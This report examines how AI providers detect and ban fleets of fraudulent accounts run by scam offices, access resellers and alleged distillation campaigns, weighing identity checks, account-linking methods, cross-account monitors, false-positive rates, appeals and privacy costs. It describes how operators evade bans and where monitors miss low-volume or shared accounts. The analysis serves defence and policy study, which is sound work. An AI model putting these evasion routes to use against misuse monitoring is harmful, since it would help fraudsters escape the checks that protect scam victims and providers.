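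Cutting off scam offices' access to AI could increase their demand for captive workers if they went back to typing everything by hand. Automation could reduce that demand but lead to more scams. There is little evidence for either effect so far, and the Poipet network was still advertising for chatters while using ChatGPT to write and translate its messages.

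## Providers' reports on fleets of fraudulent accounts

Providers' reports on scam networks describe what the operators typed but contain little about how they got their accounts. The best evidence on that comes from cases in which one AI company secretly copies another's model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a cheap way to pass on a large model's abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, and companies often use it on their own models. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

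The laboratories accused of this employ expert researchers, so they are not low-skill operators. But like a scam office, they need many accounts that the provider cannot easily link to one another. They often get these accounts from access resellers, as did the studio behind the fake dating apps.

### How an access reseller works

Resellers first collect accounts. According to Anthropic, they open thousands with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from real customers. Premium subscriptions are another source. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes companies that buy them in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

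The reseller then puts a server between its customers and the provider. A customer's software sends a request to this server, which forwards it through one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer. If the provider bans that account, the server switches to another, and the customer may not notice. Anthropic calls such a network of accounts a "hydra cluster" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The accounts are spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that sell access to Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

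If the invented ten-person scam office bought access through such a reseller, the provider's account and payment records would show the reseller's details instead of the office's computers, network address and bank card. Only the text of the requests would still come from the office, and the reseller might spread the requests across thousands of accounts. If the office sent 3,000 requests a day through a pool of 5,000 accounts, most accounts would carry one or none of them on a given day.

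Most customers of such a service are probably not scammers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a programmer there who wants it has to use an intermediary. The regional restriction therefore sends these services paying customers, who help fund infrastructure that scammers can also rent. Anthropic does, however, have national-security reasons for keeping the restriction.

Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations, and Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. It also says that another Chinese company, MiniMax, set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. The shell company sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose is to collect the conversations. If a scam office used such a service, the romantic messages it generated might end up in another company's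 training data.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as coming from their own models. An operator who left Anthropic for either company could therefore have ended up using Claude again, through an account someone else had opened.

### The accounts Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns and at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

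The September report describes in more detail how the accounts were set up. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, which it says used two main pools of accounts. The first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. A residential proxy sends traffic through a household's internet connection, so the provider sees an ordinary home IP address. Account holders can discard a disposable email address without loss and replace a virtual card number without waiting for a physical card.

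Each of these has honest users, but few people use all three. Suppose that 2 percent of honest new customers use a disposable email address, 3 percent a residential proxy and 10 percent a virtual card. If these habits were unrelated, only 60 honest customers in a million would combine them. But they are related, because someone who worries about privacy may well adopt all three. Even if that made the combination ten times as common, a provider with a million honest new customers would find 600 of them alongside the 5,000 fraudulent accounts. The combination is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an account, but banning every account that has it would still ban hundreds of honest customers.

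When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival companies were using the same resellers.

Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate how busy the accounts were.

| Campaign, as Anthropic attributed it | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
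| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | Up to 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, as reported in June | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customers | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

The averages are rough because they assume that every account was active throughout the period, and Zhipu's row covers only one part of its traffic. But the differences are too large for this to matter much. An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, at least among users who type their requests by hand, while one that sends six looks like ordinary personal use. A limit on each account's use would have hampered Alibaba on its busiest day but would not have affected Moonshot.

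Moonshot's accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. These locations probably refer to network addresses, and they do not mean that anyone paid for Japan's expensive phone numbers.

The June figures come from a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the number of accounts, and *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the dates, 22 April to 5 June. In September Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May and early June, more than 120 million remain. Either the campaign continued on a larger scale after Anthropic sent the letter, or Anthropic had at first missed most of it. Both possibilities are discouraging, because by then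 Anthropic had more reason to watch Alibaba than any other company.

### Matching reports and denials

OpenAI has described a similar campaign against its own models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the first activity to early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of only four each, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring of networks. It linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for the link, and it was not sure that all of the activity was connected.

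Google has published less evidence on accounts. Johnson cites security experts at Google and elsewhere who say that Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets, but gives no count from Google. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) shows that both companies were already warning about distillation in February.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert cited in the article, Tian Feng, called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

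China's commerce ministry has rejected the American agencies' advisory as groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, several independent researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence for the claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was lacking (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Erik Cambria, a professor in Singapore, said that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry (TechInformed, *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*).

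Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders cannot check its attributions because it has not published the underlying records. But much of this dispute matters more for trade policy than for low-skill misuse. If Anthropic were wrong about Alibaba, somebody would still have run nearly 5,000 accounts with throwaway emails and virtual cards and had a second pool ready. The counts also come only from Anthropic, but OpenAI's experience makes fleets of this size believable.

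### Banning a network at once

Anthropic says it tries to trace reseller accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The second Alibaba pool shows why. The operator learns from each ban which accounts the provider has noticed, and can then change whatever they had in common. If the provider waits until it has found both pools, it can close them together, and the operator has nowhere to move its traffic that day. But the abuse continues while the investigators wait.

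OpenAI also bans linked accounts in bulk, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report on a post that OpenAI published that November. OpenAI's stated aim is to limit the material distillers can collect and make collecting it slower and more expensive. It does not expect to shut them out completely.

To identify the organisation, Anthropic compares network addresses, technical information sent with the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the requests fitted the company's published product plans. Other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same actors.

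A scam office has no published product plans or staff with public profiles as AI researchers. Its payroll records can identify it, as in Poipet, but only if it handles payroll through the same accounts. Tracing the reseller will usually be easier, because thousands of accounts depend on its servers and payment methods. Anthropic tried this too in May 2026, when it worked with partners to take down relay networks that carried traffic from countries where it does not offer Claude.

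Closing a reseller's whole network cuts off customers with very different purposes. The scam office that used the model to translate loses access, but so does the Chinese programmer, a paying customer who broke Anthropic's regional rules but didn't defraud anyone. Accounts outside the network are also at risk if they share a card, device or address with it.

On 8 November 2026, Chinese users complained of mass bans at OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the banned accounts included many resold or shared accounts, as well as student accounts and accounts registered in countries with low prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. Some users insisted that they had never shared anything, and one group said they had only used the free version to read papers. OpenAI had not commented, and banned users do not always admit why they lost their accounts. But OpenAI does sometimes ban people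 by mistake. It had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and restored the account with an apology 11 days later.

### Accounts that hide who is using them

A provider that carefully reviews a single account may still be reviewing the activity of several people. Anthropic describes one account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before its first use. In a few days, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through it. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. Anthropic identified the reseller in this case by tracing the logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

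An account that a reseller shares among several customers is hard to judge by its behaviour. If one customer writes dating messages, another debugs software and a third studies viruses, a summary of the whole account doesn't describe any of them. Rapid changes of subject are a useful sign of a content farm, but here they may only mean that several people are using the account. The provider can compare individual conversations across accounts, where the scam office's messages would still resemble one another. It would then know that one of the reseller's customers was running a scam, but would have little chance of telling which one.

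Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the account is genuine. Anthropic reports that criminals it links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took AI keys belonging to one of their targets from that company's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The business and its payment details were real, so checks on how the account was opened would have found nothing wrong. The provider has to notice that the account is being used in an unusual way for that business, then cancel the key without treating its owner as a criminal.

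Such keys can be easy to find. One of the group's members downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A scam office could not do this itself, but it could buy the keys from someone who had.

Contracts that prohibit the provider from storing conversations leave another gap, although banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such contracts. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can look back later for patterns.

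Anthropic found a platform that exploited such an arrangement. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not available, sent their traffic through American servers and used a no-storage service to hide the content. Its developers built it using resellers and fake accounts outside the no-storage service, where Anthropic could read what they wrote about their customers. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developers returned within days and soon held subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners that store nothing.

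The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends some checks that do not require reading conversations. It says providers should watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that immediately go to their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These checks would be suited to detecting a subscription that a whole team shares around the clock. They would miss Moonshot's six requests a day, and they might flag an honest programmer who leaves an agent running overnight. The agencies also want providers to share information, since operators spread their work over several providers.

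The agencies also suggest that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This is riskier than a ban when the suspicion is wrong, because an honest customer would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal.

### Identity checks

Anthropic asks users to prove who they are when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

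In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. 机器之心 reports that around 2 November 2026 the company also began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. OpenAI planned to introduce rules on 20 November requiring companies that pass on access to its models to get approval. This should make it easier to tell honest intermediaries from transfer stations, provided that the honest ones apply.

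There is very little evidence of how well identity checks work. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it has challenged or how many failed. Failures would also be hard to interpret, because a reseller and a person who dislikes handing over a passport may both leave. The price of resold access might be a better measure. If the checks make accounts harder to replace, that price should rise relative to the official price, and outside researchers could track it.

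The checks have limits. A stolen key belongs to a customer who may already have passed a check, and a check on a reseller's account identifies at most one person, however many customers use it. Anthropic also checks an account only after something looks wrong, so an account that sends six ordinary requests a day may never be checked. Checking everybody at sign-up would close that gap, but millions of honest people would have to hand over their documents.

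Those documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into a contractor's systems might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. A provider could reduce this risk by having the images deleted soon after the check, but it would then find it harder to recognise a banned person who returned with a different document.

Other people have no suitable identity documents. Refugees may have lost theirs, and some poor people never had any. A Chinese student living in Paris has a valid passport, but because Anthropic does not serve China, she may have to prove where she lives as well as who she is. An honest person with one account will often give up when faced with such obstacles, but a scam office can hire someone to get around them.

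If a stranger charged the scam office 20 dollars to show a passport and take a selfie, forty accounts would cost 800 dollars, less than many romance scammers take from one victim. If a dozen of a reseller's customers shared an account, each would pay less than two dollars. But replacing a banned pool of 5,000 accounts would cost the reseller 100,000 dollars every time, and it would have to find 5,000 willing people. Alibaba could presumably continue at that price, but a reseller that offers Claude at a tenth of the official price might not, and a scam office is most likely to use that kind of reseller.

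A large scam compound could use its own workers to pass identity checks instead of paying strangers. If 300 people work there, its managers may have access to 300 passports, and they can order the owners to pose for the camera. The provider would then record a trafficked worker as the verified holder of a fraudulent account, and the worker would still be banned after returning home.

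## Tests of methods that detect coordinated accounts

Many of a farm's money-saving habits leave traces in a provider's records. The table lists seven of these habits, mostly from the fieldwork and cases already described, with the signal each one produces and an honest customer who would leave the same trace.

| What farms do | What a provider could see | Who else looks like this |
|---|---|---|
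| Work in shifts | Accounts that start, pause and stop together, or one account that is busy day and night | A call centre, or a programmer whose agent runs overnight |
| Share equipment | Many accounts on one device or network address | An internet café, a library or a student house |
| Rent the same software | Requests with identical formatting or the same long instructions | Customers of one popular app |
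| Buy through resellers | One account whose languages, subjects and writing styles keep changing | A family that shares a login |
| Sign up in bulk | Accounts opened within minutes of each other, with email addresses on one pattern | A school class or a firm's new employees |
| Pool payment | One card behind many accounts, or a string of single-use cards | A manager who pays for a team, or a customer afraid of card theft |
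| Reuse scripts | The same messages and biographies in many conversations | A translation agency with a dating site as a client |

*Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), written for Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, reports interviews with people who had worked against fraud inside large online platforms. The interviewees stressed that "one signal is never enough". A legitimate user who moves house gets a new network address, and a family business may use one account from several places. The interviewees most trusted a match with an account that the platform had already removed, such as the same device, address or payment details.

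### Linking accounts, then grouping them

Social networks worked on this problem long before AI providers did. They usually link accounts that share equipment or act at the same time, then group the linked accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, one such system, which ran at Facebook and Instagram.

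SynchroTrap reduces each action to the account, the time, and an object, such as the network address behind a login or the Instagram profile followed. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen close together in time, say within an hour.

The system then scores each pair of accounts by dividing the number of matching actions by the two accounts' total actions, counting each match once (the Jaccard similarity). If one account logs in ten times in a week from an address, another logs in twelve times from the same address, and eight of those logins match, the score is 8 out of 14, or 57 percent. Two strangers who use the same café might match once or twice.

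SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity score is above a chosen threshold, then groups all accounts connected by a chain of links. Two members of a group need not resemble each other, so a legitimate customer could be grouped with a farm's accounts by resembling just one of them. To reduce mistakes, Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Its security staff chose that minimum because almost all the users in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

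In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. Security staff checked random samples by hand and confirmed 99 to 100 percent of the sampled accounts, depending on the type of activity. Facebook's other methods had caught only about 253,000 of the two million, though Facebook had no other dedicated method for two of the five types of activity.

The system worked because a farm's accounts act from the same places at about the same time. The operator has a limited number of machines, and a shop that orders a thousand followers wants them soon. The operator could spread the work over more addresses or more weeks, but would then pay more or earn less.

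The 99 percent is the system's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious. Nobody knows its recall, the share of all malicious accounts that it caught. The system would have missed a scam office with forty accounts, which is well below its threshold of 200.

Malicious accounts were not always fake. Among the accounts that staff reviewed for installing rogue apps, attackers had hijacked 43 percent with malware and 21 percent by tricking the owners, while 29 percent were fake. Facebook therefore had reason to send flagged accounts a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a text-message code, instead of deleting them all. Between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts passed the challenge and were later caught again.

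*EVILCOHORT* (2015) addresses a problem closer to an AI provider's. It describes a way to find accounts that a botnet controls even if they never post anything harmful. The developers tested the method on a webmail service and four social networks and reported that it was accurate.

More recent work suggests that many farms are still easy to recognise. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese-language part of X, and X had suspended 96.8 percent of them by the time the researchers checked. The suspended accounts were newer than the others and posted on more rigid schedules. The suspension rate is only a rough test of accuracy, because X may have used similar signals or suspended the accounts for other reasons. The remaining 3.2 percent could be honest users or the more careful farms.

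Many accounts posting identical content used to be a good sign of a campaign, but *TeleTwin* (2026) counts this among the surface signals that language models make easy to avoid. Some newer systems therefore look for similar style and meaning as well as similar timing, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026).

### The same search on an AI service

An AI provider can use only half of this method. Like Facebook, it can see when accounts share addresses, devices or cards, but it seldom sees that they share a target. It has the text of their requests instead.

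Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by topic. Its developers tested it on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, and it categorized them with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars, so expense is not much of an obstacle. But sorting invented chats by topic is far easier than distinguishing a scam office from a translation agency. The *Clio* paper reports neither precision nor recall for the accounts that Anthropic later banned.

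The tool led investigators to several accounts with heavy traffic that were reselling access to Claude. It also showed that Anthropic's separate safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Scam offices may therefore be hard to catch, since translation is one of their main uses for a model.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for catching patterns, such as click farming, that no single request reveals. Anthropic introduced it when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each exchange, and then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to particular exchanges that a human reviewer can check.

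Staff judged 96 percent of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. They also measured precision and recall for the final reports, but Anthropic did not publish the results. Anthropic says its investigators have used this method and Clio on real cases.

Each report usually covers one user. If the ten-person scam office spread its work over forty accounts, Anthropic would get forty short reports, each describing a user who translates affectionate messages. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that defences of this type assume the provider can link activity to a stable identity, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks.

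### Reading across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests across accounts as they arrive. It is designed to catch hackers who split an attack among many accounts. A model gives each request a suspicion score, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the newest. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

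In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8 percent of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent of attacks at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The first monitor's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, as it would be on a real service.

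Spam and scams may be harder for this design to detect than hacking. A request to examine somebody's server is slightly suspicious even in disguise, and small suspicions can add up. A message like "I had a long day at the hospital" is not suspicious at all, so a file full of them might never reach the threshold. However, when six people spent two months trying to beat the monitor, it caught many of them because they reused variants of the same trick from different accounts, and scam offices also reuse their scripts.

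In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much the text alone reveals about coordination when a provider cannot link accounts by address, device or payment. The test mixed 50 simulated accounts that were working together to copy a model into real chat logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The detector looked for the group of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way, and compared it with the most unusual groups from earlier weeks.

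Comparing account farms with groups of honest users matters because honest users can look coordinated too. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same problem. A detector can pick out a farm only if the farm stands out more than the most unusual group of honest users that week.

Three versions of the detector were tested on 17 weeks of logs that had not been used to design them. They caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks and raised a false alarm in about 2 percent of the periods without a campaign. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost no campaigns.

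The accounts in these campaigns sent mathematics questions from a ready-made dataset, which are unusual in everyday chat. When Khilar had the accounts send real people's prompts on one narrow topic instead, an early version of the detector detected the campaign in only 12 percent of weeks. A scam office's messages are probably more like those prompts than like mathematics questions. Accounts that forward real customers' requests, as Moonshot's did, may be impossible to detect from the text alone.

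Honest teams also trigger the detectors. When ten accounts tested the model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the three detectors raised alerts in 87 to 100 percent of weeks. The method detects a group with an unusual shared interest, but a person still has to find out why the group has it.

The 50 simulated accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms acceptably rare. Prompt text was much more useful in combination with other evidence. If the provider already knew 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, comparing their requests with everyone else's identified 96 to 100 percent of the whole group. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Khilar set the thresholds on the test data and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. But they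 suggest that it makes sense to identify some of the accounts through a shared card or device first, then use their prompts to find the rest.

### Fifty thousand accounts among a hundred million

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when its target is rare. If a provider has 100 million accounts and 50,000 of them belong to farms, there are about 2,000 honest accounts for every farm account.

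If a provider has 50,000 farm accounts and 99.95 million honest ones, a detector that catches 90 percent of the farm accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones will flag 45,000 farm accounts and about 100,000 honest ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are honest, so if the provider banned them all, it would ban about two honest customers for every farm account it closed.

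Now suppose the provider acts on a flagged account only if a second signal also flags it. This signal is much worse than the detector, catching 60 percent of farm accounts and wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If the two are independent, the provider acts on 27,000 of the 45,000 farm accounts that the detector flagged and 1,000 of the 100,000 honest ones. It misses 18,000 more farm accounts than it would with the detector alone but spares 99,000 honest customers.

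| Evidence the provider requires | Farm accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 45,000 | 100,000 | 31% |
| The detector and an independent signal | 27,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| The detector and a signal that often errs with it | 27,000 | 20,000 | 57% |

The detector's error rate of 0.1 percent is optimistic. If the monitor that Brown and colleagues built performed as well on accounts as it did on conversations and attacks, it would flag about 33,000 farm accounts and 1.47 million honest ones, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. Khilar's detectors failed at shares of 2.5 percent, fifty times the 0.05 percent of accounts that farms make up in this example.

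SynchroTrap avoided the problem by requiring at least 200 accounts to act together repeatedly, which honest people rarely do. A provider using this rule could be fairly confident when identifying large account farms, but would need other evidence to identify small ones.

### When two signals share a cause

The last row of the table assumes that the additional signal wrongly flags 20 percent, instead of 1 percent, of the honest accounts the detector has already flagged. This can easily happen because one innocent habit may produce both signals. For example, a customer who worries about privacy may use both a residential proxy and a virtual card.

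In the worst case, the additional signal would remove none of the detector's errors. It flags one percent of the honest accounts, or about a million, and these could include all 100,000 that the detector flags by mistake. Overlap among the farm accounts helps the provider only slightly. The additional signal catches 30,000 of the 50,000 farm accounts, so the number that both signals flag could rise from 27,000 to at most 30,000.

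A provider can reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of evidence, such as payment details and the text of requests, but some honest customers will still match on everything. For example, a translation agency in Manila might open twenty accounts in one morning, pay for them with one card, and translate romantic messages all day for a dating site. Its staff would share an address and stop for lunch at the same time. The agency would match nearly every row of the first table, and adding more signals of the same sort would only make the provider more confident in wrongly judging the accounts to be abusive.

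To find out how often the two signals overlap, the provider could count how many of the accounts cleared by its reviewers had triggered both. It would have to include some accounts chosen at random, because reviewers normally see only the accounts that a detector has picked. Someone could also ask the agency what it does.

### Country as a signal

Investigators have traced many content farms to Vietnam and many scam offices to Cambodia, but treating all customers in such countries with more suspicion could affect far more honest customers than farms. Suppose a country has 2 million accounts, or 2 percent of the provider's total, and 5,000 of them belong to farms, or 10 percent of all farm accounts. An account there is five times as likely as the average account to belong to a farm, but the country still has 399 honest accounts for every farm account.

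Location is therefore weak evidence. Learning that an account is in this country multiplies the odds that it belongs to a farm by about five, compared with sixty for the additional signal in the earlier example.

Combining country with a detector can nevertheless look better than it is. If the provider banned only the accounts that the detector flagged in this country, it would close about 4,500 farm accounts and 2,000 honest ones, so 69 percent of its bans would be correct. But it would ignore nine-tenths of the farm accounts that the detector had found, and the customers it wrongly banned would all be from this country and would lose their accounts for behaviour that the provider tolerates everywhere else.

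Location is also easy to disguise. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, according to Anthropic, and Moonshot's appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan. Cao and colleagues traced attackers' addresses to internet companies in Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but also to Amazon's cloud service. A rule against a country has the greatest effect on people who do not hide their location, most of whom have no reason to.

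Detectors that count accounts per IP address can be similarly unfair, even without a rule about countries. Large mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, so these detectors may flag people because of the phone company they use. Cao and colleagues found a few addresses that each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

Changes and mismatches in an account's location are more useful signals than its country. Gurley and Allen's interviewees look for accounts that advertise heavily in a distant country or jump back and forth between addresses. An exporter or a migrant can do either, so these signals also need support from other evidence. The interviewees want platforms to invest in every country so that none is easy for fraudsters. This is a better use of geography than suspecting everyone in a few places. Clio does not support analysis by geography, and Anthropic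 lists this limit among its precautions against misuse of the tool.

Anthropic's bans for signing up from unsupported countries enforce a rule about where the company does business and are not evidence of abuse.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are one of the few public clues to how often a provider bans the wrong people. Anthropic has published comparable figures for at least three six-month periods. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which quotes them from the company's site.

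| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Banned users appealed at almost the same rate throughout, but in 2026 their chance of success roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of reasons for bans may also have changed.

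These figures leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, there were 42,000 in the first half of 2026. If people who did not appeal were as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a farm with spare accounts. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed and publishing the result.

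According to Anthropic, a banned user appeals by logging in and filling out a form. This is harder for a user who was banned because her account resembled a stranger's than for one who knows what she did, since she can't explain a connection she doesn't know about. The provider also has a reason not to tell her what the connection was, because someone running an account farm would change any link they learned had exposed them.

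When a provider bans accounts for their links to other banned accounts, one mistake can lead to another. If it wrongly bans a student, it may also ban the flatmate who borrows her laptop, because the laptop is now linked to a removed account. But linked mistakes are also easier to correct together. If a provider wrongly bans 200 people who use the same library, about seven will appeal at the usual rate. A reviewer who notices that all seven used the library's IP address could restore the other 193 accounts without waiting for them to appeal.

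Milder measures reduce the damage when the evidence is weak. Gurley and Allen describe platforms that limit an account's posting, ask the user to verify their identity again, or keep monitoring the account. An AI provider could lower a suspicious account's daily limit, which an occasional user might never notice but a busy scam worker would reach by midday.

### The privacy cost of linking accounts

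To find 50,000 farm accounts, a provider has to compare them with the other 99.95 million. It must keep records of honest people's devices, addresses and cards, and let software read at least some of their conversations. A woman might use one account for work and another to ask about an illness. If the provider links the accounts because she uses both on the same laptop, it has connected her name to her medical questions, even if it concludes that she has done nothing wrong.

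In ordinary research with Clio, models leave private details out of the summaries, the system drops groups that contain too few people, and another model checks the results. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check, because investigators need to find particular accounts, including those in small groups. Instead, it restricts who can see the results.

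Even Clio's full protections may not keep chats private. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the chats. The share fell when Clio processed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

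*Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not conversations. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out an attack like theirs, because it did not consider outsiders who plant conversations in the data.

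The attack exploits summaries that people outside the company can read, so it does not apply directly to safety investigations, whose results stay internal. But those results are more sensitive because they can be traced to named accounts. A provider could limit the harm by deleting its records of links between accounts once a reviewer has cleared them. It would then have to investigate the translation agency again the next time a detector flagged it, unless it kept a note that the agency was honest.

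## What happened after accounts, numbers and payments were cut off

AI providers publish how many accounts they ban but very little about what the banned operators do next. The evidence is better for older kinds of online abuse, because in several cases researchers were already buying fake accounts or counterfeit goods, or counting attacks, when a company or police force cracked down. They could then compare the market before and after.

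None of these studies is a controlled experiment, because nobody chose at random which sellers to target. They also measure different outcomes. If the share of dead accounts rises to 90 percent in one study and attacks fall by 30 percent in another, that doesn't show that the first crackdown did more good.

### A purge of fake Twitter accounts

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. The merchants' sign-up software left patterns, such as screen names made from a first name and a few random letters, or forms completed within a second. The researchers built a detector from these patterns and ran it on a year's worth of sign-ups. Twitter then suspended the accounts the detector found, which the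 researchers estimated were 95 percent of all those the merchants had registered.

The team immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants it thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90 percent of the 14,067 accounts the merchants delivered. One merchant complained that all sellers had lost their stock, and another stopped selling Twitter accounts for a while. Two weeks later the team bought 6,879 more accounts, and only 54 percent of those had been suspended.

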